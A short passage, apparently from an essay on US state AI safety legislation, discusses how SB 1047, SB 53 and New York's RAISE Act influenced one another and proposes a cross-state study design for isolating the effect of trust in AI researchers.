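The outcomes also influenced one another. Wiener wrote SB 53 after SB 1047 failed, New York copied much of SB 53, and the fight over the RAISE Act led to the attack on Bores. By 2026, public attention, campaign spending and the number of serious AI incidents had all risen together, so any of them could have caused a change that seems to come from trust.

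A fairer test would compare states considering almost the same bill, with similar lobbying and similar governors, when a scandal damaged trust in AI researchers in only some of them. The people running the study would need to survey voters and legislators in all of those states before and after the scandal, and then check whether the bills changed in different ways.
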